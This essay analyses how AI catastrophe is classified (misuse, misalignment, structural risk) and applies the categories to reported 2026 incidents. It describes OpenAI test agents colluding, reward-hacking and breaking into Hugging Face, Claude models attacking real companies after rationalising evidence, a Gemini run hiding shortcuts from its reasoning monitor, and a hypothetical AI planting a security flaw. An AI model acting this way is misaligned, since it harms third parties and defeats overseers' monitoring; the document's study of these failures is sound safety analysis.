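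This definition covers the agent that went to the coin's old location, which did not fit well under any of the causes in Yampolskiy's grid, because the agent itself had learned the wrong goal. It also covers systems that few people would call rogue, such as Shah and colleagues' example of software that rejects loan applicants from minority groups too often. They describe a misaligned AI as "an adversary", but the loan software has no plan and is not trying to deceive anyone. Their category is therefore much wider than the "rogue AI" of Hendrycks and colleagues.

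They worry most about "deceptive alignment", which is closer to the traditional fear. An AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows people do not want, and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve it. In their example, an AI writes software and earns a reward each time its developers accept a piece of its code. It learns to care about getting code accepted rather than about writing good code. At first, it gets code accepted by writing good code. Once the developers trust it and check less of its work, it slips in a security flaw that lets it release code without review.

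Shah and colleagues thought such an AI would need three things. Its training would have to reward something other than what its makers wanted, which the researchers considered very common. It would have to be able to plan, which they considered very likely as AI improved. And it would have to generalise from its training to an undesirable long-term goal. They were much less sure about this last step, which they rated anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, because they had seen AI systems learn wrong goals but not long-term ones.

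The paper covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but not full superintelligence, and leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" for later. It assumes that progress will not stop at the human level, and that AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research, so that the company can prepare for the next few steps and then revise its methods. If one step is very large, the methods might not be ready.

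### Matching remedies to categories

The case for separating mistakes from misalignment is that a remedy for one can make the other worse. AI systems make mistakes because they lack ability or information, so Shah and colleagues recommend making them more capable. But deceptive alignment depends partly on planning ability, and a more capable AI is also more useful to a terrorist. A company that mistook a misaligned AI for an error-prone one might make it more dangerous by making it more capable.

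Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes because nothing is trying to defeat it, whereas a criminal looks for ways around a safeguard and a misaligned AI might do the same. This is partly why Shah and colleagues thought mistakes were much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, and left them out of most of the paper. They allowed for two exceptions. Competition might push armies to use AI where a single error could be disastrous, and an AI doing scientific research might invent something without realising that it was dangerous.

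The second exception means that even a perfectly aligned AI could cause a catastrophe. For example, it might design a new compound with destructive properties that it had no way of foreseeing. Shah and colleagues accept that their main approach to alignment, giving human overseers access to everything the AI knows, would not help in such a case.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think AI can in principle be aligned without increasing this risk. To prevent misuse of aligned AI, they recommend more robust systems, methods that control what an AI can do, and above all good governance.

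Google DeepMind's plan deals with part of this tension by aligning the AI with its developer rather than with every user, so that it can refuse a user's harmful request. But Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm that goes against the developer's intentions. If a company built a superintelligence to seize power for its owners and the machine obeyed, neither definition would apply. Bostrom included a very similar scenario among his "shrieks" in 2002.

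The paper describes its four areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Its example of a mixed case is a misaligned AI that persuades a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself from the developer. Shah and colleagues would respond with the remedies for both misuse and misalignment. This is a sensible way to use overlapping categories, because a developer can apply both sets of remedies without deciding which category the case belongs to.

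The boundary between mistakes and structural risks is harder to apply. A mistake involves only a short series of outputs, while a structural risk is supposed to develop slowly enough that people could in principle respond. The "flash crash" of 2010 had no single culprit but took only minutes, so it fits neither description well.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

By this time there were so many lists of risks that researchers began to compile them. The AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues maintain at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks from existing classifications. Their search found 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of these using software that learned which articles were likely to be relevant, and stopped when it indicated that the rest were not worth checking. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended others, and the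 version published in March 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

To sort them, Slattery and colleagues started with existing schemes and changed them until they fitted the material. One of the resulting taxonomies concerns causes and asks three questions about each risk. They could answer at least some of these for 1,480 of the risks:

| Question | Answers in the 2026 version |
|---|---|
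| Whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%; humans 38%; other 21% |
| Is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes 35%; no 35%; unclear in the rest |
| When does the risk occur? | After deployment 62%; before deployment 13%; other 25% |

The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding. "Other" includes risks that come from people and AI together, and risks whose source the original authors left unclear.

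The percentages show that the writers were close to evenly divided over whether to blame AI or people. They count entries in written lists, so a danger that twenty authors mention can count twenty times, however unlikely it is. Slattery and colleagues did not record how probable or severe the risks were, so the percentages do not show that AI systems cause more harm than people do.

The database can classify the same catastrophe differently depending on how a source describes its cause. Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks come from the interaction between people and AI, and that attributing them to one or the other is a simplification. For example, a superintelligence might take the Earth apart to calculate pi. If the cause is the machine's decision, the outcome is intentional, because the machine expects it and it serves the machine's goal. If the cause is the programmers' choice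 of goal, the outcome is unintentional. The classification of timing could change as well, since the programmers made their error before deployment and the machine acts afterwards.

No one has formally tested whether other people would classify new risks the same way. Slattery and colleagues also did not have two people independently extract and code every risk, which would have reduced errors.

Their other taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm and has 24 subdomains. A misprogrammed superintelligence fits most naturally under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Another subdomain covers AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons. The average document covered only eight of the 24. Risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in 7 per cent of the documents, even though Critch and Russell had made them a main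 theme in 2023.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

The repository shows which risks people write about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries to find out which of the same 24 subdomains experts consider most serious. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

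For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Participants did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

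Saeri and colleagues then ranked the risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the top five, with misaligned AI added for comparison:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
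| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |
| Misaligned AI | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

Misaligned AI missed the top five, but the experts gave it a higher chance of causing a catastrophe than false information, which made the list. The ranking is based on the whole range of possible harm, so a risk that is nearly certain to do moderate damage can rank above one that will probably do little but might kill millions. The chance of catastrophe is more relevant to existential risk, and on that measure misaligned AI is about level with competition between AI developers.

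Even this column is a poor measure of extinction risk. The study counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, though humanity would recover from it. The study also stopped at 2030, whereas Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI covered a century and counted only permanent losses of humanity's potential.

Saeri and colleagues defined dangerous capabilities to include harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and simple failures, so the category's high position does not show whether experts feared people or machines more. Risks that required a person to use AI as a weapon belonged under weapons and cyberattacks instead. Some of the fear of misaligned AI is therefore probably counted in the first row of the table, but the results do not show how much.

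This overlap was a problem for the survey's design. Saeri and colleagues chose the 24 subdomains partly because they regarded them as mutually exclusive, so that experts would be rating different things. But Slattery and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the survey, write that some risks span more than one domain. The percentages in the table cannot simply be added, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under two headings.

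Different people also rated different risks, because participants gave severity ratings only where they claimed expertise. Of the participants, 125 claimed expertise in misaligned AI and 71 in false information. Specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also point out that experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

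When participants could choose up to three main concerns from the full list, their answers varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 per cent. Dangerous capabilities were again among the top five, but misaligned AI was not.

In their written comments, participants disagreed about misalignment at a more basic level. Some denied that AI has goals of its own and attributed any harm to the human values it had absorbed. Others thought AI's deceptive abilities were already well established, and expected AI agents to be capable of long, sophisticated cyberattacks by 2030. Because participants disagreed about whether misalignment exists, their estimates of its probability can be expected to differ, and averaging those estimates does not resolve the dispute. All participants answered before the AI incidents of 2026.

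### METR's review of misalignment at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats misalignment as a separate category in its risk report. The company claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR (October 2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

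Assessing misalignment requires different evidence from assessing misuse. A company can test its safeguards against misuse by asking its own staff to play the attacker, as Shah and colleagues recommend. In misalignment, the possible attacker is the model itself, so a good result could mean that the model has no harmful goals, or only that it recognised the test.

METR's best guess in the review was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

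Limited capability is reasonable grounds for thinking a particular model is safe, but the argument weakens with every improvement in ability. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that, for misuse, a company can rely on a model's lack of a dangerous skill only until the model acquires it, after which the company needs safeguards that work.

Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that monitoring, one of Anthropic's safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

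## Assigning the AI incidents of 2026 to categories

In 2026 AI agents broke into the computer systems of several real organisations. None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity, but unlike the imagined catastrophes that most typologies sort, they left detailed records. Investigators could read what the agents did and much of the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. If it is possible to trace a disaster to an AI, a person or an organisation, it should be easiest in cases like these.

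### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of hidden data from a target program by using one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They took control of parts of its live systems and copied private code. KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

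Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to an attempt to cheat. Many agents had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness gave them no way to reach the flag. Within hours they found another way to produce correct flags. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the flags. Instead they spent days trying to fool the imagined scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how it worked.

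METR used AI analysts to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

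METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the analysts' account was misleading. The agents' own words are better evidence that they knew they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

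On this evidence, the incident belongs under rogue AI, as a case of proxy gaming, because the agents pursued a passing score instead of the skill the score was meant to measure. It also fits Google DeepMind's category of misalignment, since the agents knowingly did something their developer did not want.

In a lawsuit filed in November, California attributed the attack to a different cause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He contrasted this explanation with "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face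 rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure test environments.

On Bonta's account, the break-in was an organisational risk, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as an accident arising from weak safety culture or poor security. OpenAI's own technical report contains evidence for this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents that were in the same kind of test and already using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI took the affected system offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

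The same report also supports METR's account. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. This cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. The impossible tasks mattered too. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

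METR's findings and the lawsuit are therefore compatible, because METR examined what the agents were trying to do, while California asked who should have prevented it. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the adequacy of the safeguards and the origins of the behaviour in training, so its report neither supports nor contradicts California on those points. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that investigations of such incidents should cover both an agent's motives and how training and deployment produced them. The lawsuit also relies on the agents' misbehaviour, since a badly secured test would have done little harm if the models had behaved well. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint as accusing OpenAI of developing models that ignore instructions, cheat and try to deceive monitors.

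Later experiments suggest that changing either the models' training or the instructions and software they ran with might have prevented the attack. OpenAI found that its research models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level when they ran with the instructions and software of its public coding product. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack, none of eight released Claude models attacked Hugging Face, but a variant trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. Neither experiment reproduced the real incident, and Anthropic tested its own models, not those involved in the attack. Still, the results give little reason to attribute the attack to a single cause.

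If the pressure to develop models quickly came from competitors, the break-in also fits a third category, because it was partly the result of an AI race. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This statement is a weak defence of OpenAI's decisions in June and July, but it is a reason to expect the risk to remain if only one company changes.

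### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, and the internet was open. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

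| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Briefly suspected that the internet was real, then explained the evidence away |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Decided it was on a replica of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
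| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

In July, when Anthropic knew of only three incidents, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. In September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models were also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic also regretted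 having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

The new verdict rested on experiments, most of them with Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could interpret the evidence correctly but did not do so once it had committed to a plan.

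Anthropic also reran the incident from the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs either way. Only a clear statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of runs. These results count against the explanation that the model was simply mistaken about where it was.

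This moves the incident from one category to another in Google DeepMind's scheme. The attack on real companies was a mistake if Claude made it because its instructions were wrong, since the reason then lay outside the model. It was misalignment if Claude had the correct information and reasoned its way around it, which puts the reason inside the model. Accurate instructions might be enough to prevent a mistake, but misalignment of this kind requires changes to training. The classification changed between July and September even though the attack itself did not, so a classification made soon after an incident deserves less confidence than one based on experiments.

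The misconfiguration was still necessary, since Claude could not have reached these companies from an isolated environment. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the open connection alone did not cause the harm, because a more careful model would have stopped when it saw where it was. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a similar case without any misconfiguration, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model again took unauthorised actions.

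The human and machine faults can also affect each other. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which uses an AI to review records afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them. If this monitor had missed a real attack, it would be correct to attribute the failure both to poor oversight and to the model's biased reasoning.

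Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Because the company was investigating its own products, there is reason to wait for METR's independent investigation of the same incidents. The September findings were, however, less favourable to the company than those it published in July.

### The same attack on a person's orders

The attack on Hugging Face would count as malicious use if a criminal had ordered it, though it might have looked much the same to the victim. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July. The damage alone could not show whether a criminal had directed the agents. Establishing that required the developer's records, which a victim may never see.

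The categories may also become linked over time. OpenAI expects attackers to copy and refine the cooperating groups that its own agents formed by accident, and to use them for more sophisticated attacks in the near future. These attacks would be malicious use, because people would choose the targets and intend the damage, but they would be based on an incident that began as misalignment. OpenAI also advises organisations to use several independent security controls, because groups of agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration. If a victim had only one weak defence, that would also help explain the attack, and the victim, unlike the attacker, might respond to regulation or advice.

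### A penalty in the wrong place

Bostrom's phrase "badly programmed" fits a small error at Google better than it fits any of the break-ins. Google's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to see whether a model is taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained that a penalty for shortcuts in one training run accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

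Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. A developer who checked only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking.

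Google was the only investigator, but unlike the investigators of the break-ins, it had a comparable training run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about why the shortcuts became more common, which could have happened because they earned rewards.

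The run was small and not part of any released model, so the error did no harm outside the company. It would fall under mistakes before deployment in Yampolskiy's grid, and Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call it an organisational accident. But what the model learned resembles deception, one of the mechanisms they list under rogue AI. The origin of the fault and the resulting behaviour therefore belong in different categories, even though what happened is hardly in doubt.

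The case also differs from the accident at OpenAI in which a reversed reward made a model write offensive text. That fault was obvious by the next morning, but the fault at Google made the model's reasoning look better, so a company without a second way of detecting shortcuts might never have found it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In all these explanations, the cause lies in a model, a person or a company. Some of the behaviour at Hugging Face seems to have come from contact between agents instead. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. OpenAI listed messages from other agents among the main causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

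OpenAI traced this cooperation partly to training. It trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalised this to unofficial channels. In rare cases during training, agents left notes in shared systems, other agents found them, and the training reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing on data the agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

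A developer who tested such agents one at a time could miss what they do together. METR judged that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. But the agents' influence on one another is hard to separate from motives they already had. Many had impossible tasks and so had their own reason to cheat, and only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample cited an assignment from another agent.

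The history of the message board suggests that no single agent was essential. An agent known as PHASEONE10841 founded the main board, but other agents had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier, and agents in previous runs had been exchanging messages since May. Removing the founder would probably have changed little, which fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion for a structural cause.

The comparison with an avalanche or an arms race is imperfect, however, because OpenAI ran all the agents and could have separated them or stopped the test. No single authority has that control over rival companies or states. Most of the agents also ran on the same model, so their agreement may partly reflect a tendency they shared from the start. Structural causes help explain how the agents behaved in this incident, but they do not make OpenAI any less responsible. If agents belonging to many companies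 influenced one another in the same way, it would be much harder to say who should have stopped them.

### From small incidents to superintelligence

The break-ins provide better evidence of power-seeking than the hide-and-seek game that Hendrycks and colleagues cited in 2023. On real systems, agents with narrow tasks looked for login details, computing resources and, in the case of Mythos 5, money, though nobody had given them these things as goals. But there is no sign that they wanted power for anything beyond their tasks. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, and METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Shah and colleagues were least sure that training would produce an AI with a harmful long-term goal, and the incidents do little to settle that question.

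The incidents also complicate the argument that an AI will resist being switched off. At OpenAI, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, to get information for the others. One agent asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". Many volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of passing the test, so they had little left to protect. An AI whose goal depended on its own survival might behave differently. But a group of AIs could be hard to stop even if none of them tried to save itself.

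The failures of these agents are a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave. OpenAI's agents misunderstood how their test worked, and METR did not see them find a general way to fool the scorer. Their attack slowed when many runs ended at once, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face then shut out the rest. People coped with this attack, but that does not show whether they could cope with attackers that made fewer mistakes. The number of incidents also cannot give a probability of catastrophe, because they happened in tests where models were told to attack things and ran without the usual safeguards.

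Investigators learned much of what they know from the written reasoning of agents that rarely tried to mislead people. Google's accident shows that a small training error can make such reasoning less informative. If more capable systems reveal less, causes will become harder to assign just as incidents become more serious. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

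## Arguments for and against separating agent-driven from human-driven catastrophe

As with the Hugging Face break-in, whether an AI or people drove a catastrophe depends on what "drove" means. It can mean having the goals that steer the catastrophe, taking the last step towards it, or being responsible for it. The same catastrophe can be agent-driven in one sense and human-driven in another, so an argument against one version of the distinction may not apply to another.

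### Three versions of the line

On the goals version, a catastrophe is agent-driven if an AI's goals steer events towards it and no person intended it. A goal steers events towards an outcome when whoever has the goal changes course to reach that outcome. For example, if people block one route, a superintelligence programmed to compute more digits of pi looks for another. A boulder rolling downhill stops if something blocks its path.

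An obedient machine also changes course when someone blocks it, so one still has to ask whose goal it is pursuing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI statically aligned with someone if its goals match that person's goals now, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching when the person's goals change. Suppose a dictator orders a superintelligence to starve a province and relents a week later. A dynamically aligned machine stops, which shows that the dictator controlled it throughout. A machine that is only statically aligned continues, although nobody wants it to any more. In that case, the catastrophe begins as human-driven and becomes agent-driven without any change in the machine.

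Some harms have no goal behind them. In a story by Critch and Russell, employers use a free algorithm to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to live. The police use the same algorithm, so they investigate the unemployed more closely and arrest more of them, and the algorithm learns from news of the arrests. Nobody in the story wants to create permanent outcasts, and the algorithm only makes predictions. The case counts as human-driven only if that label covers negligence and the effects of institutions as well as intentional harm.

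Classifying catastrophes by who acts last gives odd results, though it seems more concrete. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI tricks someone into mixing the proteins it needs, so a person performs the last act without knowing its purpose. When a tyrant's machine kills on command, the machine acts last. Under this classification, the AI's plot would therefore count as human-driven and the tyrant's killing as agent-driven. Identifying the last act has a narrower use in preventing harm, because it is the final chance to intervene and a check at that point can work even if nobody knows whose plan it is. For example, a laboratory that refuses to make dangerous DNA protects people whether the order comes from a terrorist or an AI.

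The responsibility version of the distinction depends on whether "responsible" means answerable for a catastrophe or merely a cause of it. If it means answerable, probably no catastrophe counts as agent-driven. No branch of Critch and Russell's decision tree, for example, ends with the AI itself being responsible.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the causal meaning. They divide risks by whether the main responsibility lies with people who use AI as a tool (misuse), with AI systems that behave unexpectedly (misalignment), or with the way AI interacts with complex social systems (systemic risk). But they describe misalignment in their summary as something that can occur whatever the developers intended, and in a later passage as something that occurs despite good human intentions. An AI built to destroy humanity is misaligned under the first description and a case of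 misuse under the second.

The version based on goals is the most useful of the three for prevention because it identifies whose goals would have to change. The arguments below concern that version.

### Why the line may be a mistake

People build every AI, so every AI catastrophe is arguably a human one. Critch and Russell weaken this argument by comparing AIs to the many colonies that began by depending on a home country, later became able to support themselves, and then revolted. The intentions of the English investors who paid for the first settlements don't fully explain the American Revolution. But an AI's makers have much more influence over its goals than those investors had over later colonists, so they account for more of what it does.

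Deployment is a more serious difficulty. An AI with the wrong goals can do nothing until somebody runs it, and they may do so because of a race or carelessness. Grey and Segerie address this by treating races, accidents and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers", which make misuse, misalignment and systemic risks more likely or more severe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that competition often works through other causes, for example by shortening tests or bringing forward a release. A catastrophe can then be called agent-driven even if a race made it likely. This approach works less well when competition is the main danger, as when rivals go to war over who will lead in AI although all their systems work properly.

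People and AI systems can also use one another. A malicious person can release an agent that nobody can stop, and an agent with its own goals can hire, deceive or blackmail people. Grey and Segerie add that misuse can lead to misalignment by corrupting an AI's training. A saboteur who only wanted to embarrass a company might give its AI a goal that neither the saboteur nor the company intended. On the goals version, a catastrophe is agent-driven if an agent pursuing its own goals hired people to help cause it, or if the goal the saboteur accidentally created led to it. The released agent is harder to classify, because its goals at first match those of the person who released it.

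Whether the obedient superintelligence is misaligned depends on whom it is supposed to serve. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use A for the group whose goals the AI is aligned with. Members of A can use the AI for their own benefit, and nothing in its goals limits the harm to anyone outside A. If A is a dictator's family, the rest of humanity may be no better off than under a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi. A could also include every being with a moral claim, which would leave no outsiders to harm.

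A writer who measures alignment against all of humanity could call a superintelligence that obeys a dictator misaligned. That would erase the distinction between agent-driven and human-driven catastrophe in the case where it seems clearest. Specifying in advance whose intentions count preserves the distinction. If the makers' intentions count, the dictator's machine is aligned and the danger comes from the dictator. This is a choice of definition, but it separates two situations that need different responses.

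### What the line is good for

One argument for separating the two is that they need different safeguards. Better alignment does not stop a tyrant from misusing an AI. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the usual argument about misaligned AI, in which capable systems whose goals conflict with human goals seek power, and humans permanently lose control. No step requires a malicious user, so vetting every customer perfectly would not weaken the argument.

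Alignment can even help a tyrant because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, nobody can carry out a long plan with an AI that does not reliably follow it. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more helpful and honest, which also makes it more likely to give accurate help to someone planning an attack. Developers train models to be harmless as well, but a small amount of further training can undo this. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method, in which an AI supplies much of the feedback, could make harmful systems easier to train.

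How much a technique increases misuse depends on who can use it. Anyone who can send a model messages can try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. Retraining it requires the developer's permission or a copy of the model, and editing its internal representations requires access to its inner workings. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives everyone all of these options. Restricting access is therefore a natural remedy for misuse, but it does not correct a model's goals.

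Improving alignment does not simply replace one danger with the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that partial alignment could combine both dangers, because an AI might be obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still unreliable enough to turn on its owners later. Some remedies also work for both dangers, such as preventing the theft of a model or keeping it away from weapons. The argument from remedies therefore shows that the distinction is useful, but not that each danger needs an entirely separate programme.

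Another argument for separating the two kinds of catastrophe is that an AI agent adapts to countermeasures. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts such an agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not "trying" to spread. A power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it, and might be more intelligent than they are. Blocking nine leaks out of ten removes most of a contamination problem, but an agent may use the one route left open.

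The ability to adapt separates AI agents from passive hazards but not from human enemies, because tyrants and terrorists also adapt. Unlike an AI, however, a tyrant can fear punishment, will eventually die, and needs supporters who may desert. Developers can also run an AI thousands of times in tests and retrain it before release, which no government can do with a tyrant. Police work and deterrence are therefore poor substitutes for alignment research, even though they too deal with opponents that plan.

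Not every misaligned system adapts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* says that an AI may do great harm without seeking power, but argues that such harm is easier to limit because the system has only the power people have already given it. Software that unfairly rejects loan applicants is misaligned in Google DeepMind's broad sense, but it does not resist being replaced. The argument from adaptation applies only to systems that plan and have a reason to resist.

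Researchers disagree about how many misaligned systems would have a reason to disempower humanity. Sharadin argued in 2024 that extreme power need not serve a goal better than moderate power, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks might be small for an AI much more capable than people. They also distinguish closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limit in time or space. Extreme power is much more useful for open-ended goals, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build AIs with such goals.

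Another objection is that an AI might act on a mixture of habits learned in training instead of pursuing one goal consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system with such habits could still plan, and that the habits might favour seeking power if training had rewarded it. They consider the danger credible but not established, and accept that some misaligned systems may pose much less risk of takeover than others. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a mathematical proof that seeking power would be the best strategy in an idealised model does not show that a trained system will follow that strategy or succeed.

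### A substitution test

One way to apply the goals version is to change one part of a catastrophe at a time and ask whether it still happens. The first change is to replace the AI with an equally capable one that does what its makers intend, while keeping the same people, with the same motives, carelessness and competitors. The second is to keep the original AI but put different people in charge after it exists and before anyone releases it. These people are careful, wish nobody harm, test the system properly and are free to wait.

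If making the AI aligned would have prevented the catastrophe but making the people careful would not, the catastrophe is agent-driven. In the reverse case, it is human-driven. If either change would have been enough, the catastrophe needed both a faulty AI and faulty human decisions. If neither would have been enough, the cause lies elsewhere, as when an aligned AI invents a substance whose danger nobody could have foreseen.

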